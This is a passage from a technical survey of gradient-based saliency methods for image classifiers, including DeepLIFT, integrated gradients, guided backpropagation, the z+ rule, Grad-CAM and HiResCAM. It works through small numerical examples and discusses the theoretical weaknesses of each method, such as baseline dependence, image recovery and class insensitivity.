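$$(-1)\times 0.5\times(-1)\times(2 - 0) = 1.$$

DeepLIFT assigns the input 1, the whole difference between the two outputs. It also handles the car with two visible wheels better than the raw gradient does, assigning each wheel 0.5 instead of zero.

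The contributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline, even with two pixels. The table gives them for the small network at $(1, 0.5)$, with black as $(0, 0)$ and white as $(1, 1)$.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, black baseline | 5.67 | −1.67 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 5.67 | −1.67 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT, white baseline | 0 | 2 | 2 |
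| Occlusion, one pixel at a time with black | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Pixel 2 counts against the class when the baseline is black and for it when the baseline is white. Pixel 1 gets none of the score with the white baseline because it is already white. Each division is correct for its own baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the baseline by what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes averaging over several baselines.

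DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree exactly here because the network has only one layer of ReLUs. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients, since average slopes do not obey the chain rule in general. Ancona and colleagues still found the two highly correlated on most tasks. The exceptions were networks that multiply activations together, such as gated recurrent networks, where DeepLIFT can also lose completeness.

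Neither method handles every interaction between pixels. Suppose a network computes the smaller of two inputs as $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$, with $i_1 = 3$, $i_2 = 2$ and a baseline of zero. The Rescale rule, integrated gradients and gradient times input all give $i_2$ all the credit, although the output would be 0 without $i_1$. Shrikumar and colleagues propose an alternative, RevealCancel. It measures the effect of a unit's positive inputs with and without the negative inputs and averages the two results, and it treats the negative inputs the same way. In this example, it gives each input a score of 1.

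"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" tested the methods by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to turn one MNIST digit into another. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule chose the pixels best, and replacing it with the Rescale rule made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which led the researchers to infer that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. Erasing a pixel sets it to zero, which is also the baseline for DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient times input, so the test favours them over methods without a baseline. The test also used only one small network, and photographs may contain more redundant evidence than digits do.

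### Giving the biases a share

DeepLIFT never credits the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret take the opposite course and keep the biases' shares in the explanation. A bias works like a weight on an extra input that is always 1. With these inputs added, the network has no biases left, so the earlier proof applies to the enlarged input and gives

$$S(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_j}.$$

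Srinivas and Fleuret call the pixel terms and bias terms together the full gradient. In the small network, the pixel terms are 5 and −2 and the second unit's bias term is 1, for a total of 4. A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position of a feature map. Multiplying that bias by the derivative at each position gives a grid that can be laid over the image, with each cell corresponding to a patch of pixels.

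The full gradient handles saturation differently from DeepLIFT because it describes the function near the image rather than the change from the baseline. In $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, it assigns the output of 1 to the first constant and nothing to $x$. Assigning the score to a constant in the last layer does little to show a user which part of a photograph produced the label.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a map with only one number per pixel cannot, in general, both depend only on the linear function around the image and account for the score. A linear function of $D$ pixels has $D + 1$ parameters, the weights and a constant, so $D$ numbers cannot in general record all of them. Complete methods such as integrated gradients account for the score by also depending on where the image lies. In one of Srinivas and Fleuret's examples, the function is $3x_1 + x_2$ around both $(4, 4)$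 and $(1.5, 1.5)$, but integrated gradients from a zero baseline ranks pixel 1 first at $(4, 4)$ and pixel 2 first at $(1.5, 1.5)$, which they find counter-intuitive. The ranking at $(1.5, 1.5)$ is wrong as a measure of sensitivity but reasonable as a measure of contribution, since most of the path from the baseline to that point crosses a region where pixel 2 has the larger slope.

The heat map that they display, FullGrad, is not the exact decomposition:

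$$M = \psi(x \odot \nabla_x S) + \sum_l \sum_c \psi(B_{l,c})$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel, and $B_{l,c}$ is the bias grid of filter $c$ in layer $l$. The function $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales each grid to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. Taking absolute values removes the signs, and rescaling gives a grid that peaks at 0.01 the same weight as one that peaks at 10. The sum also omits the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. The values in $M$ therefore no longer add up to the score, and Srinivas and Fleuret describe the map as approximate.

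They kept this version because it gave the sharpest maps and did well on their main tests. A version that keeps the signs did better on the task of turning an 8 into a 3, and they recommend choosing $\psi$ to suit the evaluation that matters for the application. A good result for FullGrad therefore depends partly on the choice of $\psi$. The proof of completeness also does not apply to the displayed map.

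### What the shares assume

All these methods give each pixel one number and treat the numbers as parts of a sum, but a network's response to losing several pixels is generally not the sum of its responses to losing each one. In the small network, the occlusion values of 3 and −2 match the effects of blackening each pixel separately. They add up to 1, but blackening both pixels lowers the score by 4, so no pair of numbers can match all three results.

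Ancona and colleagues turn this into a general test. A map passes for groups of size $n$ if, for every group of $n$ pixels, their contributions add up to the change in the score when all of them are set to zero. Occlusion of single pixels passes for $n = 1$ by construction, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline passes when $n$ is the total number of pixels. They prove that the methods they compare, which include gradient times input and DeepLIFT, pass for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. They also measure the correlation between predicted and actual changes for random groups of pixels. On Inception V3, a large network for ImageNet photographs, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change.

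Dividing the score among pixels also requires a meaningful zero. Gradient times input always implicitly uses an input of zeros as its baseline. Image software often subtracts the average colour of the training images first, so zero stands for that colour instead of black. Shifting all the inputs by a constant may also change the map, even if the first layer's biases are adjusted to keep the network's output the same.

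Kindermans and colleagues point out that the z-rule also assumes everything in the input is signal. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST digits with increasing amounts of random noise. The z-rule maps were very crisp on clean digits and deteriorated as the noise grew, while the raw gradient maps had a noisy background from the start and stayed fairly stable. Their evidence is example pictures from one small network, but the effect follows from the formula, which multiplies each pixel by its derivative, so background pixels can receive a score once noise makes them nonzero.

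### The image inside the map

Multiplying a map by the input makes it resemble the photograph, and critics object that this resemblance may have little to do with the network. A bright outline in the image stays visible in the product even if the derivatives poorly indicate what matters. Ancona and colleagues concede that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself, and Kindermans and colleagues attribute the crispness of z-rule maps partly to zeros in the background.

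Ancona and colleagues reply that measuring contribution requires the product, as in the investment example. The equivalence proof strengthens their reply, because the z-rule produces the same map without multiplying a gradient by an image. The z-rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each supplied, and the pixel values enter this calculation because the score depends on them.

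This justifies the formula, but it doesn't justify treating sharp outlines as evidence that a map is right. Multiplying an image by almost any set of derivatives would preserve some of the image's structure, even if the derivatives came from a network with random weights.

The product can also hide evidence. In a handwritten 4 that Kindermans and colleagues examined, the raw gradient map marked the gap between the two upper strokes, where extra ink would turn the digit into a 9. The z-rule gave almost no relevance to anything outside a digit's strokes, because the background is black or nearly black. The empty gap can help distinguish a 4 from a 9, but with black as the baseline its contribution is zero by definition. DeepLIFT can give the gap a non-zero value with a grey or white baseline, but it then measures the strokes against that baseline too.

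## Backward rules that discard negative signals

The z-rule and DeepLIFT carry negative values back to the pixels, where evidence against a class can offset evidence for it. Another group of single-pass methods drops negative values during the backward pass. Their maps have sharp outlines and little background noise, and Sixt and colleagues note that practitioners like to use them. But much of the sharpness comes from the image, and most of these maps barely change when the target class changes.

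### Three masks for one ReLU

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, to show which pattern in an image had caused a particular activation inside a classifier. DeconvNet sets all other activations in that layer to zero and runs the layers in reverse. Max pooling keeps each maximum but not its position, so the forward pass records the positions in "switches". The reverse pass uses these switches to put values back in their original positions.

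Simonyan and colleagues connected DeconvNet with the gradient. DeconvNet differs from ordinary backpropagation mainly at the ReLU. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, ordinary backpropagation blocks values according to the forward-pass activations, whereas DeconvNet blocks them according to the values coming back from the layer above.

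Guided backpropagation applies both masks. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues developed it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) for networks that shrink their feature maps with stride-2 convolutions instead of max pooling. DeconvNet failed on these networks, which have no pooling switches.

Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and $r$ the signal that reaches it in the backward pass. In the small network at $x = (1, 0.5)$, the three hidden units have $z = (1.5, 0.5, -0.5)$ and receive $r = (3, -1, 2)$. These values of $r$ are the weights that connect the units to the score.

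| Rule | Passes $r$ if | Signals passed | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | $z > 0$ | 3, −1, 0 | $3\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 1 = 5$ | $3\cdot(-1) - 1\cdot 1 = -4$ |
| DeconvNet | $r > 0$ | 3, 0, 2 | $3\cdot 2 + 2\cdot(-1) = 4$ | $3\cdot(-1) + 2\cdot 1 = -1$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $z > 0$ and $r > 0$ | 3, 0, 0 | $3\cdot 2 = 6$ | $3\cdot(-1) = -3$ |

DeconvNet includes the third unit, even though that unit output 0 for this image. Nothing in DeconvNet's calculation depends on the image, so it produces the map $(4, -1)$ for every input to this network. In a network with max pooling, the image can affect the map only through the switches, which explains why DeconvNet failed without them.

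Guided backpropagation does depend on the image, but it leaves out the second unit because that unit lowers the score. It gives pixel 1 a value of 6, although the actual gradient is 5. Pixel 2 still has a negative value because there is no ReLU between the pixels and the first layer of weights.

In a deeper network, guided backpropagation gives a pixel a positive value only if at least one path of active units connects it to the score with a positive derivative at every step. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes the method this way. The condition holds because, at each layer, a sum can be positive only if one of its terms is. Evidence that raises the score through two negative steps is therefore lost. Suppose a cat's ear weakens a unit that responds to dogs, and that unit lowers the cat score. The ear raises the cat score, but guided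 backpropagation blocks the negative signal at the dog unit.

### A threshold and a positive-only share

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed a stricter filter called Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad. It passes the signal only where the product of the unit's activation $a$ and the signal exceeds a threshold:

$$a\,r > \tau.$$

At each layer, $\tau$ is a chosen percentile of these products. After the last layer, RectGrad multiplies the result by the image and sets negative values to zero. The products in the small network are 4.5, −0.5 and 0, so with $\tau = 0$ only the first unit passes its signal, as in guided backpropagation. Multiplying $(6, -3)$ by the image gives $(6, -1.5)$, which then becomes $(6, 0)$.

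Kim and colleagues found that the maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles. They suggest this is because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero too. For their comparisons with other methods, they used the 98th percentile, which leaves only the most prominent parts of the object.

The final multiplication introduces its own bias. ImageNet pixel values are usually centred around zero, so medium-grey areas get low scores however the network uses them. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) demonstrates the effect on photographs of great grey owls and proposes leaving the multiplication out.

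The z+ rule applies the same idea to relevance propagation. It divides a unit's relevance only among the inputs that contributed positively:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{\max(0,\,a_i w_{ik})}{\sum_h \max(0,\,a_h w_{hk})}\,R_k.$$

This rule appears under several names. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) replaces a hard-to-compute Taylor expansion of the whole network with a simple one for each neuron. It uses the z+ rule wherever a layer's inputs cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, and a related rule at the pixels. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) treats each share as the probability that an input wins a competition among all the inputs to a unit. A unit's value is then its overall probability of winning.

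In the small network, only the first hidden unit contributes positively to the score of 4, so it gets all the relevance. Only pixel 1 contributes positively to that unit, so the map is $(4, 0)$. For the second class, whose score is $T = 2h_1 + h_2 = 3.5$, the same steps give about $(3.33, 0.17)$. Both maps are complete, but they look nearly identical once software rescales them to the same brightness. Gradient times input gives $(5, -2)$ and $(5, -0.5)$, which shows that pixel 2 counts against both classes, and four times as much against the first, while the z+ rule can't show this because all its shares are positive.

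### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation produces a recognizable picture of the input even when the network's weights are random, so the picture need not reflect anything the network has learned. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves why this happens in a simple case, a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, whose weights are all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

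Cut the image into overlapping patches $y_j$, one for each position of the filters. Let $w_i$ be the $i$-th filter and $V_{ij,k}$ the weight from that filter at patch $j$ to class $k$. Up to a scaling factor, the guided backpropagation map for class $k$ is

$$s_k(x) \propto \sum_j D_j^\top \sum_i \max(0, V_{ij,k})\; w_i\,\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y_j > 0],$$

where $D_j^\top$ puts the result for patch $j$ back in its place in the image. For each patch, the formula adds up the filters that were active there, weighted by the positive parts of their class weights.

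With many filters, the inner sum comes close to its expected value. The class weights and the filters are independent, so the expected value is a product of two averages. The average of $\max(0, V_{ij,k})$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$ for every class, which removes the class from the result. For the filters, the ReLU keeps only those that point to the same side as the patch. Their components at right angles to the patch are as often positive as negative and cancel out, but their components along the patch are all positive. The average is

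$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\,\mathbb{1}[w\cdot y_j>0]\bigr] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

Each patch therefore comes back scaled to a fixed length. Combining the overlapping patches gives approximately the original image, if we also assume that the patches have similar lengths and ignore the borders.

Both masks are necessary for this result. The class weights average to zero without the backward mask, so the image cancels out, and the filters average to zero without the forward mask. Nie and colleagues prove that the true gradient and DeconvNet both give approximately random noise in this network.

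The number of filters needed grows with the size of each filter, because every additional dimension adds random error. For a filter with $p$ weights and an error of $\epsilon$, the bound is roughly $p/\epsilon^2$. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so a few thousand filters are enough for an error of 0.1. In a fully connected network, each "filter" covers the whole image, so it has 150,528 weights for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

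Nie and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on a photograph of a tabby cat. It produced a recognizable cat in a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, but noise in a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and the image reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters. So the picture depends on the small filters as well as on the two masks.

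Adding max pooling made DeconvNet produce a recognizable cat too. A ReLU never outputs less than zero, so the largest value in a block usually comes from an active unit. The pooling switches therefore send the signal mostly to active units, which has roughly the same effect as the forward mask. They sometimes pick an inactive unit or skip an active one, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet maps. Greater depth makes little difference in a random network, because the signal that reaches the first layer is still approximately a set of independent normal variables.

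### The theory in trained networks

The weight vectors of trained filters are not spread evenly over all directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges activate few filters and mostly disappear from the map. Guided backpropagation in a trained network therefore recovers only part of the image, mainly the outlines that pass through the convolutional layers.

The theory's explanation of why the class still makes no difference after training is weaker. Nie and colleagues compared the weights of two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG16 and found very similar histograms. They conclude that the backward pass produces almost the same image from every neuron in this layer. But a histogram only counts the weights of each size, so two neurons with the same histogram can have their large weights on completely different features.

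Direct measurements support the conclusion better. Nie and colleagues made maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the true gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, with both random and trained weights. They also made a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a panda that caused VGG16 to label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The raw gradient map changed considerably, while the other two methods' maps stayed almost the same.

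Kim and colleagues argue that RectGrad avoids image recovery because the proof doesn't cover it. Its threshold varies from layer to layer and uses a product that does not follow a normal distribution. But a method can break the assumptions of a proof and still have the result it proves. Kim and colleagues also show example pictures in which RectGrad responds to a changed label. Sixt and colleagues tested RectGrad on 200 images at the recommended 98th percentile and found that its maps hardly depend on the network's later layers. This evidence is stronger than the example pictures because it covers more images.

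### Products of non-negative matrices

The z+ rule does not fit Nie's analysis, since it has no mask on the backward signal, but it has a similar weakness. Sixt and colleagues found the reason in the algebra. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l^+$ made of the positive shares, so the whole backward pass is one long product:

$$R = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, v.$$

The vector $v$ at the end selects the class, and $Z_1^+$ belongs to the layer next to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one as the number of matrices grows. Every column of such a matrix is a multiple of a single vector $c$, so the matrix has the form $c\gamma^\top$ and

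$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c.$$

The result points in the direction of $c$ for any $v$. The class changes only the factor $\gamma^\top v$, and rescaling the map for display removes that factor.

The proof follows the angles between the columns. A matrix with no negative entries has columns that all lie in the positive quadrant, or its equivalent in more dimensions, where they span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix adds the columns together in positive amounts, so the new columns must lie inside the old cone. Repeating this makes the cone narrower. For example, take

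$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13\\ 13 & 14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The angle between the two columns falls from about 37° to 13° and then to 4°. A negative entry can prevent the angle from shrinking. For example, the columns of $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ stay at right angles no matter how many times the matrix is multiplied by itself.

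The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row has a non-zero entry in both, which here means that two units draw on entirely separate inputs, as units at distant positions in a convolutional layer do. In convolutional layers, the signal first converges locally, settling on one direction at each position, while its strength can still vary across the image. Fully connected layers link every position to every other, so the signal converges globally.

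The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many layers, so its relevance to a real network depends on how fast the product converges. Sixt and colleagues simulated this using random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG16's layers. After seven multiplications, the product's columns were indistinguishable at the computer's numerical precision.

### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues introduced a measure for real networks called cosine similarity convergence. They replace the relevance at some layer with two random vectors, propagate both back through the remaining layers and compute the cosine of the angle between them at each step. A cosine near 1 means the starting vector no longer matters. They applied the measure to VGG16, ResNet50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

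Nearly all the methods with modified backward rules reached a cosine of at least 0.99. These included guided backpropagation, which the matrix theorem doesn't cover because its backward pass uses a mask that depends on the signal and so isn't a fixed product of matrices. With the z+ rule, the median cosine was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The z-rule and DeepLIFT did not converge.

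Sixt and colleagues also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the z+ rule gave nearly identical VGG16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

Letting some negative relevance through doesn't necessarily help. A more general rule multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and subtracts $\beta$ times the negative shares, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The common choice of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ still converges. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, VGG16 converges less, but its maps are noisier. ResNet50 still converges considerably with these values.

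Practitioners often use the z-rule in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. In VGG16, the target class then changes how bright each area of the map is, but not which details appear within it. This helps less in ResNet50 because the last feature maps are only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions mix information from almost the whole image.

DeepLIFT also tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but it lets them affect each other. At a weighted sum, a negative contribution that passes through a negative weight becomes positive:

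$$r^{+}_{l} = M_{>0}\odot\bigl(W_+^\top r^{+}_{l+1} + W_-^\top r^{-}_{l+1}\bigr).$$

Here $W_+$ and $W_-$ hold the positive and negative weights, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two signals, and $M_{>0}$ selects the units whose activation exceeds its baseline value. Sixt and colleagues removed the exchange between the two signals and left the rest of DeepLIFT unchanged. The modified method converged, as the theory predicts, because each signal then passes through its own chain of matrices without changing sign relative to the other. This is strong evidence that mixing the signs keeps DeepLIFT from converging.

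Some repairs compare classes instead. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, for example, sends back the difference between the signal for a class and the signal for its opposite, computed by reversing the signs of the last layer's weights. Sixt and colleagues agree that this increases class sensitivity, but add that the negative entries occur only in the last layer, so a network with more fully connected layers below it would lose the difference again.

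Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most images in the standard datasets show only one kind of object. If a photograph contains only a cat, a map that outlines the cat looks right for "cat" even if the map for "dog" would show the same outline.

### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule. They measure alignment as the cosine of the angle between map and image. All three methods, they show, filter the backward signal in a way that increases its inner product with the layer's activations. For guided backpropagation this takes one line. The activations $a_i$ after a ReLU are never negative, so

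$$\sum_i a_i\max(0, r_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i a_i r_i.$$

In the small network, the inner product with the image rises from 3 for the true gradient to 4.5 for guided backpropagation, and the cosine rises from 0.42 to 0.60.

Their first theorem extends Nie's result to any such filter and to any random weights that favour no direction, not just normally distributed ones. The second theorem states that if the hidden units' weight vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, a signal that matches the hidden activations gives a map at least as well aligned with the image as the map from a signal with random, independent values. Alignment at one layer thus helps alignment at the next, which Zheng and colleagues call a cascade.

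They replaced the true gradient with each of these rules one layer at a time, starting from the top of VGG16. The cosine similarity between the map and the image increased as more layers were replaced, and it was higher with random weights than with trained ones. The theory only partly explains this difference, because trained weight vectors are not as close to orthogonal or as equal in length as the theorem requires.

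Zheng and colleagues also claim to predict behaviour better than the earlier theories do, but their tests only partly support this. In one test, they drew random weights from a ring, which favours no direction, and from a uniform distribution over a cube, which favours some directions. The ring weights gave about the same alignment as normally distributed weights, and the cube weights gave much worse alignment. This supports the broader theorem but does not contradict Nie and colleagues, who proved only that normal weights are sufficient.

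To test the rank-one theory, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them. In the fully connected layer, they kept only 0.25% of the inputs. The maps lost much of their content, although Zheng and colleagues had understood Sixt and colleagues to mean that no change to the upper layers should matter. But deleting so many weights makes columns of zeros and columns at right angles much more likely, and Sixt's theorem excludes those cases. It also removes the signal from most positions in the feature maps, and convolutional layers spread the remaining signal only locally.

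A third experiment fits the rank-one account well. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its positive activations. From high layers, both gave the same map. They took this as evidence that large activations do not cause the insensitivity. The result is also close to what cosine similarity convergence measures, since two different starting vectors end in the same direction.

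### Information used or image recovered

Zheng and colleagues disagree with the earlier papers mainly about what the maps mean. They hold that the maps show what input information the network uses, not how important each pixel is. On this view, class insensitivity is not a defect, since the network may use the same outlines to calculate every class score.

Some evidence supports this reading. In their examples, a trained VGG16 kept the edges of a bird and lost the leaves and branches behind it. They then used a middle layer's activations as the backward signal and found that colour disappears in the lower layers and background in the higher ones. Nie and colleagues had already concluded that trained convolutional layers determine which patches survive, so the theories are consistent on this point.

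The claim that these maps show what the network used is harder to defend. In a random network, the maps recover the whole image, even though the network has learned nothing about which parts matter. The activations gave the best alignment, yet they contain no information about the class being explained. A map made without class information can show what passes through the filters, but it can't explain why "cat" scored higher than "dog".

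Zheng and colleagues tested their interpretation by feeding guided backpropagation maps back into a network trained on CIFAR-10, as if they were images. They measured how closely the last layer's contributions to the class score matched those for the original image. Predictions with a close match were more often correct, so the measure could help identify likely errors. But a map that copied the image would match perfectly, so the result doesn't show whether the maps capture the information the network used or just recover the image.

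### Target-selective gradient backprop

In 2021, Cheng and colleagues tried to restore class sensitivity by strengthening negative signals instead of discarding them. They examined individual units in the input to VGG16's last layer. One unit that raised the "tiger cat" score responded to the heads of both cats and dogs. Another unit lowered the score and was negative for a cat but positive for a dog or background, so they describe it as encoding "non-cat". A backward pass through only the units with negative contributions picked out the cat quite precisely, because two negative steps make a positive one. Guided backpropagation blocks the paths that contain these negative steps.

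Their method, target-selective gradient backprop (TSGB), multiplies the negative weights of the last layer by

$$E = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_i x_i w_i^+}{\sum_i |x_i w_i^-|},$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$ are the positive and negative parts of its weight to the class. If $P$ is the total of the positive contributions, the adjusted contributions add up to $(1-\alpha)P$. With $\alpha = 1$, positive and negative evidence balance exactly. In the small network, $P$ is 4.5 and the negative total is 0.5, so $E = 9$ and the second unit's weight changes from −1 to −9. The best values of $\alpha$ in their tests were 0.8 for VGG16 and 0.9 for ResNet50.

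In the convolutional layers, TSGB ignores the weights and divides each output's signal equally among the active inputs under its filter, whichever feature map they belong to. Below the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the class can therefore affect the map only through one number for each of the 14 × 14 positions. The finer details come from the activations, which are the same for every class. TSGB can thus show which object in a photograph belongs to the class, but it cannot show that two classes depend on different details in the same place.

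Both parts of TSGB improved localization on ImageNet. With ordinary gradients, boxes drawn from the VGG16 maps had an error of 52.99%. Changing the backward pass only in the fully connected layers reduced the error to 48.60%, changing it only in the convolutional layers reduced it to 51.70%, and changing it in both reduced it to 43.46%. These boxes test plausibility, and Cheng and colleagues chose the best brightness threshold for each method. On ResNet50, TSGB's error was 40.49%, barely below the 40.73% of Grad-CAM, which stops at the last convolutional layer and doesn't try to recover pixel detail.

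## Maps from feature-map gradients and higher-order derivatives

Grad-CAM scores the cells of a convolutional layer's feature maps instead of individual pixels, then enlarges the resulting small map to the size of the image. Its localization nearly matched TSGB's on ResNet50.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM generalizes an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks with a particular ending. These networks average each of the last feature maps into a single number (global average pooling) and feed the averages into one fully connected layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in the map, and $w^c_k$ the weight from map $k$ to class $c$. Without the bias, the class score is

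$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

Swapping the two sums turns the score into a sum over positions, and the bracketed expression is the CAM value at each position. With the factor $1/Z$ included, these values add up to the class score, as *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) notes. CAM therefore satisfies completeness over the cells of the last feature maps.

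VGG16 has three fully connected layers and no global average pooling, so using CAM means replacing those layers and retraining. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that the modified network misclassified 33.40% of images, compared with 30.38% for the original. The maps also explain the modified network instead of the original.

Grad-CAM needs no retraining because it gets the weights from gradients:

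1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Send the derivative of the class score back to that layer, which gives one derivative for each cell of each feature map.
3. Average the derivatives over each feature map, to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results and set negative totals to zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation.

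Steps 3 and 4 are

$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

In a network that ends with global average pooling, the class score has the same derivative with respect to every cell of a feature map, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM map up to a constant factor, with the negative values removed. Selvaraju and colleagues remove them because they expect those cells to belong to other classes, and they found that localization got worse without this step. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the regions that lower the class score.

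### Why the map is coarse

The last feature maps of VGG16 have 14 × 14 cells, so Grad-CAM computes 196 values for an image of 50,176 pixels, one for each square of 16 × 16 pixels. Interpolation makes the map look smooth but adds no information. It also matches each cell to the part of the image at the same relative position, although the cell's activation depends on a much larger patch.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. They expected its features to respond to object parts, and it still retains the spatial information that fully connected layers lose.

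A coarse map can be enough to reveal a bias in the training data. The Grad-CAM paper describes a VGG16 trained to tell doctors from nurses with 250 search-engine images of each, which reached only 82% accuracy on test images. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training data, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Accuracy rose to 90% after images of female doctors and male nurses were added. The improvement supports the diagnosis that the model relied on gender, though counting the men and women would have revealed the same imbalance.

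### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM restores the fine detail by enlarging the Grad-CAM map and multiplying it pixel by pixel with a guided backpropagation map. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the resulting map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears but not the dog.

The class mainly affects which region of the product is bright, through the 14 × 14 map. The lines inside that region come from guided backpropagation, which barely responds to the class. Sharp stripes in the product are therefore weak evidence that the stripes led to the label.

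To measure class sensitivity, Selvaraju and colleagues showed maps of images containing two kinds of object to 43 crowd workers and asked which object each map depicted. The workers were right for 61.23% of the guided Grad-CAM maps and 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps. Guessing would give 50%, so guided Grad-CAM helped only modestly.

The Grad-CAM paper tested faithfulness by comparing maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for guided Grad-CAM, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. These results support the paper's conclusion that its maps are more faithful than those from guided backpropagation, but a correlation of about 0.25 means that Grad-CAM and occlusion maps still rank much of the image differently.

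### How averaging misplaces evidence

Averaging the gradients discards information about where a feature matters. Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map with two cells, which feed directly into the class score with weights −1 and 5.

| | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient (the weight) | −1 | 5 |
| Actual contribution to the score | −2 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM, with an average gradient of 2 | 4 | 2 |

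The right cell provides all the evidence for the class, and the left cell counts against it. Grad-CAM still ranks the left cell first because its activation is larger. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single average weight, which can reverse the sign of the whole map but cannot strengthen the feature in one place and reverse it in another.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the feature maps:

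$$M_{ij} = \sum_k A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

In the example, this gives −2 and 5, the actual contributions. The formula is gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels.

If a network ends in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer is guaranteed to show how much each location contributes to the class score. The score is a bias plus the sum of all activations times their weights, and its derivatives with respect to the activations are those weights. Each cell of the map is therefore the sum of the weighted activations at that location, and it is positive exactly when they raise the score overall.

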